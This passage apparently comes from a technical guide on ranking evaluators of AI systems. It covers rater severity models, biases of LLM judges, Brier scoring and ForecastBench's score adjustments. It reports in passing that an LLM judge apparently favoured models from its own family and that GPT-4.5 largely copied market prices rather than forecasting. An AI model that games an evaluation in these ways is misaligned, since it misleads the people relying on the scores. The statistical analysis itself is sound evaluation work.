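The expected score is 3 when *x* = 0 and 4 when *x* = 1.17. Adding back each rater's severity gives the quality:

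M: 0 + 1 = 1.00

N: 1.17 − 1 = 0.17

| Reply | Score given | Estimated quality | Expected score from H | Expected score from L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 3 (by H) | 1.00 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| N | 4 (by L) | 0.17 | 2.3 | 4.0 |

N has the higher score, but M is probably the better reply, and we would expect either rater to score M higher. One score per reply is weak evidence, though. M's lead of 0.83 logits has a standard error of about 1.6, so establishing a lead of this size would take about 14 independent scores per reply.

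A rater's scores on different criteria are often not independent, because the rater's overall impression influences all of them. Psychologists call this a halo effect. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) found that asking an LLM judge about each criterion in a separate call halved the effect.

### Severity and accuracy

A harsh rater is not necessarily a bad one. In this example, two raters score five replies that also have scores in an answer key:

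| Reply | Answer key | Harsh rater | Erratic rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 3.4 | 2.4 | 3.4 |

Neither rater matches the key on any reply. The harsh rater's scores are always exactly 1 point too low, so adding 1 to each makes them all correct. The erratic rater's scores have the right average, so there is no overall bias to remove, but they are off by 1.6 points on a typical reply and have a correlation of only 0.03 with the key.

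A rater's severity should count in the ranking if the buyer will apply a fixed pass mark to the raw scores, because severity then affects what passes. The threshold of an evaluator who gives yes-or-no verdicts matters in much the same way. If the buyer can correct the scores for severity, only the error that remains should count.

Correction also can't do much for a rater who gives nearly everything a 1, because those scores contain little information. *A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment* (Wang, Wu and Qiu, 2025) proposes an index for pass-or-fail ratings that reflects this loss. It measures how steeply a rater's chance of passing a student rises with the student's ability. In the plain many-facet model, with student abilities on a standard bell curve, the index is 1 for a rater whose severity matches the average student and about 0.3 for one who is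 three logits harsher.

**Fit statistics** measure how erratic a rater is. A rater's *outfit* is the average of the squared standardised residuals, now computed from scores instead of right-or-wrong verdicts. *Infit* is similar but gives less weight to cases where the model assigns one score a probability close to 1. Both should be about 1. Cong and colleagues, in their October 2026 study of news summaries, flag raters using the conventional range of 0.5 to 1.5. If L gave a 1 to a reply of quality 0, the squared standardised residual would be 10.7, enough to raise L's outfit over 20 scores from 1 to about 1.5. A value far below 1 can mean that a rater gives middling scores to be safe.

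The expected scores come from the panel, however, so fit statistics measure consistency with other raters more than accuracy.

**Discrimination** is how strongly a rater's scores respond to quality, and the plain many-facet model assumes it is the same for every rater. Wang and colleagues point out that two raters who pass equally many students therefore get the same severity, even if one mostly passes the strong students and the other does not. Generalised versions of the model let discrimination differ between raters. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) also estimates how much a rater's severity varies from case to case, and whether it depends on the case the rater saw previously. These additions need many scores per rater, for the same reason that item discriminations need many verdicts.

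**Agreement with an answer key after correcting for severity** is the most direct measure of accuracy. The organiser estimates each rater's severity on some of the keyed cases and measures the error that remains after correction on the others, because using the same cases for both steps would make the error look too small. If a rater squeezes scores into the middle of the scale, the correction needs to spread them out as well as raise or lower them.

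### How much LLM judges differ in severity

Sunkavalli preregistered an analysis plan, then had 12 LLM judges score 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's school-leaving exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The harshest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points on average, yet every judge's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation ignores constant differences, so the judges would have seemed nearly interchangeable from the correlations alone. On a second set of essays, in English, the standard deviation of the judges' severities was 8 to 15 times that of trained human raters' severities.

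Sunkavalli estimates that 30 to 100 human-scored essays are enough to remove most of the error that calibration can remove. In the worst case, calibration cut the share of wrongful fails at a pass mark from 56% to 10%. It did not remove each judge's disagreements with people about individual essays. Adjusting for severity also did not change the order of the judges by more than chance would explain. Every judge had scored the same essays, so none had gained from being given easier ones.

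*Rating the Raters*, published in August 2026, directly compares LLMs with people. It uses social media comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten questions, from whether a comment is disrespectful to whether it calls for genocide. The researchers kept the estimates, based on the human ratings, of how hateful each comment was and how difficult each question was. They then estimated the severity of nine LLMs from their answers on 70 comments, each of which had more than 200 human ratings. Higher scores mean more hateful, so a severe rater tends to score comments as less hateful than other raters do.

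All nine LLMs were less severe than the median person, so they labelled comments as hateful more readily. Their severities ranged from −0.18 (GPT-5.4) to −1.27 (Llama 3.3 70B), so Llama's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers were about three times GPT-5.4's. Across a larger group of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be more severe (a correlation of 0.52), and so closer to people.

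A single severity estimate per model misses differences between questions. In 30 of the 90 model-question combinations, the model was significantly harsher or more lenient than its overall severity predicted. The models were harsh in judging whether a comment was hate speech but generally lenient in judging whether it dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. For one comment about violence against disabled people, 75% of human raters but only 11% of the models called it genocidal.

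The prompt also affects how severely a model rates. Reversing the order of the questions cut GPT-OSS 120B's odds of choosing the more hateful answer by nearly half. Asking one question at a time shifted MiniMax M2.5 by 0.63 logits. An organiser should therefore treat each combination of model and prompt as a separate rater, and estimate severity again if the prompt changes.

Judges can also be biased when they choose between two answers instead of scoring each one. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) combines scores and choices. It uses the many-facet model for the scores and, for the choices, adds terms for which answer came first, which was longer, and whether the judge and the model came from the same company. The paper applies this to GPT-4's verdicts in MT-Bench, a public test of chatbots in multi-turn conversations.

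By their estimates, a model from the judge's own family would win 60% of otherwise even contests, and an answer one standard deviation longer would win 54%. The corrections changed the relative order of about 10% of model pairs, partly because positions were assigned unevenly. Claude-v1 appeared second far more often than first, while llama-13b had the opposite pattern, so a preference for the second answer would help claude-v1 and hurt llama-13b.

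These estimates are less certain than the paper suggests. It treats the position bias as confirmed, but the printed 95% interval, from −0.253 to +0.076, includes zero. (The upper limit may be missing a minus sign, since −0.076 would centre the interval on the estimate of −0.165.) The estimate for family bias has no interval. If GPT-4 gave all the verdicts, the data cannot show whether it favoured models from its own family or those models were better. Models from the judge's family also moved up after the correction, although removing favouritism alone should have moved them down. The paper reports no estimates of severity.

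Katoch and colleagues also simulated tournaments between 30 models. Correcting for bias usually recovered the true ranking from fewer comparisons than plain averaging did, especially when some models appeared much more often than others. These simulations are good evidence that the correction helps when biases take the form it assumes, but real biases may not.

### Testing LLM judges with reworded prompts

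Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, test whether trivial changes to a prompt affect an LLM judge's scores. They use the graded response model, which Samejima published in 1969:

chance of a score of *k* or higher = 1 / (1 + e^(−discrimination × (quality − threshold *k*)))

The many-facet model compares neighbouring scores, whereas this one compares all scores from *k* upwards with all those below.

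The cases being judged take the place of pupils in an exam, and four versions of the prompt take the place of the exam items. One version is the original, and the others add typos, add line breaks or replace a few words with synonyms. Each version has its own discrimination and thresholds, but the quality of a case is the same for all four. For example, suppose a reply has a quality of 1.5, and the original prompt has a discrimination of 2 and a threshold of 1 for a score of 4. The reply then has a 73% chance of scoring at least 4. If the typos raise the threshold to 1.5, the chance falls to 50%.

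The first phase tests whether the judge is stable, and needs no human scores. It has two checks:

- **Prompt consistency.** For each prompt, the researchers group the cases by score, measure how much estimated quality varies within each group, and average the results. The standard deviation of the four prompts' averages, divided by their mean, should be at most 0.10.
- **Marginal reliability.** At least 70% of the variance in estimated quality should come from differences between cases, not from uncertainty in the estimates.

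The second phase compares the judges that pass the first with human raters. One measure is the gap in a judge's estimated quality between the cases with the highest and lowest scores, divided by the same gap for human raters. The other, the Wasserstein distance, measures how far the judge's distribution of estimated quality is from the human one.

Choi and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and none passed the first phase on every criterion. GPT-4o passed on three of the four criteria for news summaries. On image tasks, every judge failed the prompt check, even though reliability was 0.80 or higher. More detailed instructions with step-by-step reasoning often helped. They cut GPT-4o's variation between prompts from 0.28 to 0.01 when it rated how natural a dialogue was, but raised Qwen3 30B's from 0.18 to 0.23.

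As with hidden repeats, consistency does not prove accuracy. A judge that scored replies purely by length would probably pass the first phase. In Sunkavalli's audit, averaging two calls or fewer was enough to make a judge's scores reproducible, but the judges were still less accurate than a second trained human on three of the four English essay sets.

The second phase does not fully solve this problem. Choi and colleagues interpret a large Wasserstein distance, when the quality gaps are similar, as a sign of a lenient or strict judge. But their model pulls the average quality towards 0 for each judge separately. A judge that gives every case one point less will therefore have higher thresholds and almost the same quality estimates, so the distance will largely fail to reflect its severity. The distance also compares whole distributions, so a judge could match the human distribution while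 confusing good cases with bad ones. For a ranking, the correlations between judges' and people's scores on individual cases are more useful. Choi and colleagues found these to be 0.2 to 0.5 for text and close to zero for images.

### Cases that are hard for people and for machines

Two groups of raters can agree about which cases are good and still disagree about which are hard to judge. Cong and colleagues tested this in an October study of 1,600 summaries of news articles. Eight people (three experts and five crowd workers) and 17 open LLMs scored each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, fluency, relevance and consistency (whether the article supports the summary's claims).

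The researchers fitted the many-facet model to people and LLMs separately. They then used the average absolute residual to measure how hard each summary was to judge on each criterion.

| Raters compared | Correlation of quality | Correlation of hardness |
|---|---|---|
| All people, all LLMs | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| All people, LLMs with at least 7 billion parameters | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| Experts only, LLMs with at least 7 billion parameters | 0.69 | 0.09 |

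The experts and the larger LLMs agreed fairly well about quality but hardly at all about which cases were hard. Some of the disagreement about hardness is noise, since each human hardness value averages at most eight residuals, while each quality estimate uses scores on all four criteria. Averaging hardness over the criteria raised the correlation for all raters from 0.09 to 0.18, still well below the 0.37 for quality.

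The differences between criteria are less likely to be noise, because each criterion is based on 1,600 summaries. Cong and colleagues called a case hard if its residuals were above the median for that group of raters. On consistency, 75% of cases were hard for the LLMs and 51% for people. On coherence, the figures were 35% and 57%. Checking claims against an article may be especially difficult for small LLMs, while people may have more varied ideas of what makes a text coherent.

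Hardness in this sense reflects disagreement between raters more than error. A case looks easy if all the LLMs make the same mistake, so the low figure for coherence doesn't show that LLMs judge coherence better than people do. An organiser would need an answer key to check whether they do.

### One scale for people and machines, or two

Putting people and LLM judges on one scale assumes that they measure the same thing. An organiser can check this by having both groups score the same cases, estimating the quality of each case separately from each group's scores, and comparing the two sets of estimates. One scale is reasonable if these agree about as well as estimates from two halves of the human panel do, and if neither group's residuals are mostly positive or mostly negative on particular criteria.

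*Rating the Raters* shows that two scales can put comments in nearly the same order without being interchangeable. Across 5,990 comments, a scale based only on the LLMs' answers had a correlation of 0.92 with the human scale. But the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide were much further apart on the LLM scale, so a one-logit difference near the top did not mean the same thing on both scales.

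If the organiser does use one scale, it is safer to base it on trusted experts. The organiser can estimate the quality of the cases from the experts' scores, keep those values fixed, and then place everyone else on that scale. In a joint analysis of all of Cong and colleagues' raters, the 17 LLMs would supply 68% of the scores and largely determine what counts as quality, so people who disagreed with them would look erratic even if they were right. If the experts are also being ranked, the organiser should leave each expert's own scores out of the quality estimates used to place that expert, because including them would give the expert an unfair advantage.

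Separate scales for people and machines are better if the two groups order the cases differently or seem to interpret a criterion differently. A severity of 0.5 on the human scale then can't be compared with 0.5 on the LLM scale. The organiser can still compare a person with a machine by correcting each one's scores for severity and measuring the remaining error against the same expert answer key. This comparison is best made separately for each criterion, because a buyer might want LLM judges for fluency and people for checking facts. Without a key, the organiser should publish separate rankings for people and machines.

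## Scoring evaluators who give probabilities

An evaluator who puts a 70% chance on a model failing a safety test tells a buyer more than one who predicts "fail". But the probability is harder to score, because the model either fails or passes, and neither result shows that 70% was right. Forecasting tournaments deal with this by averaging a score over many questions. They also have to compare people who answered different questions, and ForecastBench, a public ranking of AI systems and human forecasters, shows how broad such comparisons can be.

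### The Brier score

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An evaluator who says 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the model fails and 0.7² = 0.49 if it passes. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. (Some tournaments, such as the one in *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024), use a version that runs from 0 to 2, which doubles the numbers on yes-or-no questions.)

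If an evaluator believes that the chance of failure is *q* but states *p*, the score they should expect is:

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The term (*p* − *q*)² is zero only when *p* = *q*, so evaluators get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper. Lower scores are better, and an evaluator who believes 70% expects 0.21 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%. If the score were the distance from the outcome without squaring, the same evaluator would expect 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%, and would do better by exaggerating.

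The other term, *q*(1 − *q*), is uncertainty that no evaluator can remove, and it makes evaluators look more accurate on easy questions. Suppose models fail one kind of test 5% of the time. A careless evaluator who says 15% every time expects a score of 0.0575. On tests that models fail half the time, an evaluator who knows the exact odds expects 0.25, more than four times worse.

In real data, differences between questions can account for much more of the variance than differences between forecasters. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, attributes 62% of the variance in performance to question difficulty. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) attributes 85.2% of the variance on its main panel to the question and 0.5% to which AI model answered.

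A good Brier score can also hide overconfidence, as *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) warns. Suppose half of the models fail 80% of the time and the rest fail 20% of the time. An evaluator who gives these groups probabilities of 95% and 5% expects a score of 0.18. A second evaluator can separate the models only into groups that fail 60% and 40% of the time, gives those probabilities, and expects 0.24. The overconfident evaluator gets the better, lower score, but a buyer who takes "5%" literally will release models that fail four times as often as expected.

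One check for this compares the evaluator's score with the score their probabilities imply, which is the average of *p*(1 − *p*). The overconfident evaluator's probabilities imply 0.05, but their actual score is 0.18. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* recommends this comparison partly because it accounts for difficulty. However, the comparison can't rank evaluators, because someone who says 50% to everything has an implied score and an actual score of 0.25 and so passes perfectly.

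### Three corrections for difficulty

The easiest correction to explain is to subtract the score of a reference forecast on the same question. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) uses the crowd's median at the time of each forecast. If the reference says *r*, the difference between the two expected scores is:

(*p* − *q*)² − (*r* − *q*)²

The unavoidable *q*(1 − *q*) cancels, and evaluators still do best by being honest, because their answers do not affect *r*. For example, evaluator F scores 0.06 on easy tests where the reference scores 0.04, and G scores 0.20 on hard tests where the reference scores 0.21. F's adjusted score is +0.02 and G's is −0.01, so G ranks higher. This ranking is fair only if the reference is about equally good on both sets, because three people guessing about an obscure model are easier to beat than a busy market.

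When all evaluators answer the same questions, subtracting a reference score changes every evaluator's average by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) shows this algebraically and confirms it on 25 rounds of ForecastBench.

A second correction, standardising, subtracts the average score of everyone who answered the question and divides by the standard deviation of their scores. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) uses it because its forecasters could choose which questions to answer. The tournament in *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* standardised scores for each question on each day.

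Dividing by the standard deviation can make a scoring rule that rewards honesty reward understating the risk of rare failures instead. Suppose an evaluator believes that a model has a 10% chance of failing, and that half of the other evaluators say 5% and half say 15%. The others' scores have a standard deviation of 0.01 if the model passes and 0.09 if it fails, so the same squared error counts nine times as much when the model passes. The evaluator expects a standardised score of −0.23 from saying 10% and −0.93 from saying 1%, which is much better because lower scores are better.

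The third option is to estimate each question's difficulty and subtract it. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) subtracts the systems' average Brier score on the question. The additive model described earlier also corrects for who answered each question, if it is applied to Brier scores instead of right-or-wrong verdicts.

In a small example from his paper, Murphy compared his own forecasting system, BLF, with systems that had entered one or both of two ForecastBench rounds. He scored them on the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better.

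| System | Round of 26 October 2025 | Round of 9 November 2025 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLF | 71.9 | 74.9 | 73.3 |
| Grok 4.20 | 70.5 | did not enter | 70.5 |
| Foresight-32B | did not enter | 69.3 | 69.3 |

On the questions each shares with BLF, Grok trails BLF by 1.4 points and Foresight trails it by 5.6, which puts Grok 4.2 points ahead of Foresight. Grok's raw lead is only 1.2 points, but BLF scored 3 points better in November, which suggests that the November questions were easier. The 4.2-point estimate assumes that BLF was equally good in both rounds. It also includes the noise from both comparisons, and Grok's 1.4-point deficit could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.51).

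### Joining the Brier score to item response theory

Subtracting difficulty still treats every question as equally informative about skill. Bo, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *An IRT forecasting model*, let questions differ in discrimination too. They round each probability to the nearest of six values (0%, 20% and so on up to 100%), so that only six Brier scores are possible: 0, 0.04, 0.16, 0.36, 0.64 and 1. The chance that a forecaster gets score *s* is proportional to:

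e^(discrimination × (1 − *s*) × (ability − difficulty − ρ))

Here each possible score has its own constant ρ, which is the same for all questions. If a question has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 3, and every ρ is 0, a forecaster with an ability of 1 has a 33% chance of a perfect score and an expected score of 0.13. A forecaster with an ability of 0 is equally likely to get any of the six scores and has an expected score of 0.37. With an ability of −1, the expected score is 0.77.

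Under this model, a forecaster's estimated ability depends on their Brier scores, with each score weighted by the question's discrimination, much as the two-parameter model weights correct verdicts.

Bo and colleagues tested this on the Good Judgment Project, a tournament on world politics that each year picked its top 2% of entrants as "superforecasters". They used the same 241 frequent forecasters as Merkle and colleagues, and 157 questions. The estimated abilities separated superforecasters from the rest by 2.09 standard deviations, against 1.55 for average Brier scores. Among the 130 people who continued into the fourth year, the abilities explained 39% of the variation in that year's Brier scores, and earlier Brier scores explained 37%. This is a small gain for a far more complicated method, but these people had answered nearly all the same questions, so there was little unfairness to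 correct.

The model is meant for data with more gaps. In simulations, the correlation between estimated and true abilities was 0.97 with complete data and 0.88 with 80% of the answers missing at random. It was 0.85 when the gaps depended on the forecaster's ability. The simulations did not cover the harder case in which people skip the questions they expect to get wrong.

Applied to AI safety, this model would give evaluators little credit for foreseeing an unexpected failure, which is exactly what a buyer of safety evaluations wants them to do. The model fitted poorly on 13 of the 32 questions where something changed, but on only 7 of the 120 where the status quo held. The poorly fitting questions had low discrimination, averaging 0.3 against 2.29 overall, so they barely affect the ability estimates. Bo and colleagues regard some surprises as inherently unpredictable, which would justify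 the low weight. Their model also treats a question's difficulty as constant over time, unlike that of Merkle and colleagues.

### How ForecastBench adjusts its scores

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a ForecastBench round every two weeks, with 500 yes-or-no questions split evenly between two types that count equally. Market questions come from forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket. One was whether US health authorities would report 10,000 cases of H5 bird flu before 2026. Software generates the dataset questions from regularly updated data, such as whether a swimmer will still hold a world record next month.

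ForecastBench originally ranked entrants by plain Brier score. That worked while everyone answered the same questions, and stopped working as new models arrived and old ones left. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, describe the replacement, which the institute introduced in 2025. On market questions, difficulty is the market price's own Brier score. If the price was badly wrong, the question counts as hard. Dataset questions have no market, so the institute estimates their difficulty from the entrants' scores with the additive model. (This applies to the main "tournament" leaderboard. A separate "baseline" board for models without tools uses the additive model for both halves.)

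The institute tested the method by simulating forecasters of known skill. According to *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous forum post (Dominus, 2026), the institute's technical report, *ForecastBench: Updated Ranking Methodology*, gives a rank correlation of 0.91 between the adjusted ranking and the true one. The correlation was 0.64 for plain Brier scores, 0.81 for Peer Score, which compares each forecaster with the others on the same question, and 0.78 for an absolute version of the Brier Skill Score, which compares forecasters with a reference. The adjustment is therefore a large improvement if the simulation is reasonably realistic.

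New models wait 50 days before they join the main leaderboard, because rankings based on the first few resolved questions are unstable. Dominus reports from the same document that even after 50 days, the market rankings keep only about 70% of their top quarter. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* shows what can happen without the wait. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary board that covers only dataset questions. By April, after more questions had resolved, only one did. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has an interest in such reversals, but this one is easy to believe given so few results.

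### A comparison with no shared questions

In autumn 2025 Bastani and colleagues reported an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model on the tournament board. The superforecasters had answered one set of questions in July 2024, and GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, had answered none of them. As Bastani and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison relied entirely on intermediate models that had answered some of the same questions as either the superforecasters or GPT-4.5.

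Such a chain is connected in the sense needed for a ranking, but it relies on the intermediate models staying equally good. Suppose that in July 2024 superforecasters score 0.09 and model M scores 0.12 on the same questions. A year later M scores 0.13 and a new model, N, scores 0.10. The adjustment attributes M's worse score to harder questions and puts N level with the superforecasters. But M's knowledge is now a year older. If that explains its worse score, the questions were no harder and N is still 0.01 behind. ForecastBench reduces this risk by leaving models out of the difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past the end of their training data. That also shortens each link, so the chain needs more of them.

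The estimated scores change even without new forecasts. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) reports that the superforecasters' score had gone from 0.081 to 0.086 by March 2026, although the superforecasters had made no new forecasts. That change is a quarter of their original gap with GPT-4.5.

Another approach avoids links by giving new systems the old questions. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that its system was indistinguishable from superforecasters on the 498-question July 2024 set. However, a system tested this way may learn what happened later from its training data or from a search result with the wrong date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) argues that such leaks make many results of this kind hard to trust. Murphy used four layers of filtering against them, and a second model still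 flagged later information in 1.5% of the search results that got through. An organiser therefore has to choose between the risk of leaks and the risk that linked scores drift.

### The claim that AI has caught up

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) tested whether each leading system was as accurate as the superforecasters. The one-sided *p*-values were 0.41 for a system from Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

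A *p*-value of 0.41 means that two equally accurate forecasters would often show a gap this large by chance. It doesn't show that they are equally accurate, because a test with little data rarely finds a difference. On market questions, only 57 of the superforecasters' answers had resolved by August, and together they carry as much weight as the 521 dataset answers. An analyst could make a stronger case for equal accuracy by stating in advance how small a gap counts as equal, then showing that the gap's whole margin of error falls within that limit.

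The institute cautioned that it had last asked superforecasters for predictions in 2024, that the extrapolation becomes less reliable with time, and that the results may shift as more questions resolve. It also described the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being better.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replied that the human forecasts in this comparison were two years old. The superforecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and revise. Good Judgment also objected that some market questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, are in fact dataset questions, and it asked whether the leading systems were forecasting or mostly repeating market prices. Good Judgment has a commercial reason to defend its forecasters, but the institute concedes the age of the human data.

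The human score also has an advantage that the reply doesn't mention. It is the median of several people's forecasts, which is usually more accurate than the individual forecasts. A reader of a forum copy of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 announcement, *How well can large language models predict the future*, suggested comparing one model with one person, or a crowd of models with a crowd of people.

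More recent data on human forecasters suggest the opposite of the July claim. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of analyses from the Metaculus platform, puts professional forecasters ahead of AI systems. It does not refute the ForecastBench result, because it covers different questions and different forecasters. The institute has announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. Until the questions in that round resolve, ForecastBench's human benchmark will still date from July 2024.

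### The score for copying the market

ForecastBench's tournament entrants can see the market price from ten days before the forecast is due. GPT-4.5 relied heavily on it. Its forecasts correlated with the prices at 0.994, and 26 of its 122 answers matched them exactly. Bastani and colleagues called this a shortcut that provides little evidence about the model's ability.

Dominus calculated what an entrant would score by copying the market price. The adjustment subtracts the market's own error, so anyone who submits the price on the due date gets an adjusted score of exactly zero. On 11 August 2026, that corresponded to a Brier Index of 72.3 on market questions. Entrants see an older, slightly less accurate price, and copying it would score about 70.9. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better than that. The institute's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price, barely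 better than always answering 50%. They scored 68.1 with it, which is lower than if they had copied it unchanged.

For the superforecasters, Dominus gives a Brier score of 0.0830 on their 57 resolved market questions, where the due-date price scored 0.1003:

0.0830 − 0.1003 = −0.0173

The minus sign means the superforecasters beat the market. Vaticinus Research, which develops forecasting systems, gets 0.087 against 0.131 from the institute's data on 56 of their questions. The human scores nearly agree, but the market scores differ more, probably because Vaticinus used the older price. That choice more than doubles the superforecasters' lead, so anyone who scores against a reference should state exactly which version they used.

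Dominus tested 527 entries against the price. With so many tests, a few entries are likely to look good by luck, so Dominus used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings to 5%. After this correction, 442 entries were worse than the price and none was better. Without it, two entries beat the price, Cassi's system (*p* = 0.004) and the superforecasters (*p* = 0.017).

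Dominus argues that these two deserve the uncorrected test because other people had named them beforehand. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the human benchmark from the start. The argument is weaker for Cassi's system, which the institute named because it topped the same leaderboard, so luck in the same data may have helped to select it.

The market price is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. When the market's Brier score rises by 0.10 from one question to another, the average entrant's rises by only about 0.067, so subtracting the market's full error favours people who get questions where that error was large. Dominus found that this had not helped the superforecasters. Correcting for their mix of questions changed their market-adjusted score from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

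A market-adjusted score still rewards closeness to the truth, whether or not the forecast adds information to the market price. To measure that added information, Vaticinus predicted outcomes from the price alone, and then from the price and the forecaster's probability together. Adding an AI model's forecast raised the probability given to a typical outcome by only about 0.1%, with no improvement over two years of models. Adding a superforecaster's raised it by about 9%, though this figure comes from a single round and 23 people. The measure works for groups but is much too noisy to rank individuals. When Vaticinus split the questions in half, the two rankings of AI models had a correlation of 0.09, compared with 0.87 for Brier scores.

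### An index that fell while the forecasts stayed fixed

In April 2026, Good Judgment recorded a Brier Index of 80.3 for the superforecasters on market questions and 75.8 for the best AI. By August, the superforecasters' index had fallen to 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts.

The cause is a step that makes the adjusted score easier to read. A score of −0.0173 means little to most people, so ForecastBench adds back the average difficulty of all its market questions before converting the result to the index:

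index = 100 × (1 − √(adjusted score + average difficulty))

| | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' adjusted score | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
| Average difficulty of the pool | 0.0561 | 0.0768 |
| Superforecasters' index | 80.3 | 75.6 |
| Index for copying the due-date price | 76.3 | 72.3 |

The newer questions were harder for the market, so the average difficulty rose by 37% and everybody's index fell. Dominus inferred the April average from the published index by assuming that the adjusted score was the same then. The August average matches the one in the institute's published files.

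Every entrant gets the same addition, so the order on any single day is unaffected, but comparisons between dates are misleading. On the April scale, the best AI was 4.5 points behind the superforecasters, but comparing its 75.8 from April with their 75.6 from August would put it slightly ahead. Cassi's system did later overtake the superforecasters on market questions, with an adjusted score of −0.0220, but the fall in the human index did not contribute to that. The superforecasters' lead over the copied price is the same in adjusted scores, although it seems to shrink from 4.0 points to 3.3 on the index.

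The square root causes a smaller problem. On a single question, the Brier Index is just the distance between the forecast and the outcome, which rewards exaggeration. The institute first said that the index was strictly proper, like the Brier score, but withdrew the claim after readers objected. Kučinskas and colleagues show that the incentive to exaggerate nearly disappears with ten independent questions, as long as the organiser averages the Brier scores before taking the root.

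### Predicting that a model will fail

Evaluators' probabilities can be scored only if the question will have a definite answer. An organiser who wants to know whether a model is "unsafe" could instead ask, "Will independent testers confirm a breach of this rule within 30 days of release?" Evaluators should answer before any results are out, and as many of them as possible should get the same questions.

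AI evaluation questions rarely have a market price, but evaluators can copy other numbers, such as the developer's own risk estimate or the previous version's failure rate. The organiser should choose one of these as the reference for each question and publish the score an evaluator would get by copying it. If the developer's estimate scores 0.04, an evaluator who scores 0.05 has done worse than if they had copied it, even though 0.05 looks excellent on its own. It also helps to collect two probabilities from each evaluator, one before they see the reference and one after. The first shows what they can do alone, and the second is closer to what a buyer will receive.

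Rankings that run for years need links between rounds that stay reliable. An LLM judge with fixed weights can take part in every round, and it should stay reliable for longer when assessing saved transcripts than when predicting events, since assessing old transcripts does not require current knowledge. Human evaluators need to return regularly. If the organiser tests human experts once and then compares them with each year's new systems, it will have the same problem as ForecastBench, with far fewer questions to limit the error. For comparisons over time, the organiser should publish the adjusted scores, since a rescaled index changes with the pool.

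When failures are rare, good evaluators can look almost the same as useless ones. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 tests end in failure. An evaluator who says 2% every time gives no warning of any particular failure and gets a Brier score of 0.0196, where lower is better. Another evaluator says 50% for 30 tests, which include 15 of the 20 failures, and 0.5% for the rest. This much more informative evaluator scores 0.0125. The difference of 0.007 looks negligible, but it is a 36% reduction from the score for always stating the base rate. The five failures that the better evaluator rated at 0.5% account for about 40% of its score, so one or two unexpected failures can reorder the top of the ranking.

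## Correcting for when a judgment was made

Most of the scores described so far treat an answer given the day before the outcome becomes known like one given two months earlier, so evaluators can climb the ranking just by waiting. The date affects results in other ways too:

| What changes | Who gains if nobody corrects for it | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the outcome arrives | Evaluators who answer late | Comparing answers given at the same time |
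| The developer strengthens the target | Red-teamers who tested the older version | Saved copies of each version |
| Knowledge of the target's weaknesses spreads | Red-teamers who start late | New attack goals |
| People learn the work, or tire of it | Practised or rested people | Similar schedules, repeated items |
| A provider replaces the model behind an LLM judge | Whoever the new version happens to favour | Saved cases that both versions score |

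Several of these changes can happen at once and hide each other. If a developer strengthens a target between March and October while advice on how to attack it spreads, the red-teamers' success rate may stay flat.

### A model in which items get easier

Merkle and colleagues model how forecasts improve as the outcome approaches. They take the probability that a forecaster gave to the outcome that later happened, so higher is always better, and convert it with *z*, the function used earlier to compute *d*-prime:

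*z*(probability given to the truth) = *b*0 + (*b*1 − *b*0) × e^(−*b*2 × *t*) + weight × ability + random error

Here *t* is the number of days left. The item's easiness is *b*0 when the outcome is far off and *b*1 on the last day, and *b*2 sets how fast it changes from *b*0 to *b*1. The weight sets how much ability matters on the item, much like discrimination. Average ability is 0.

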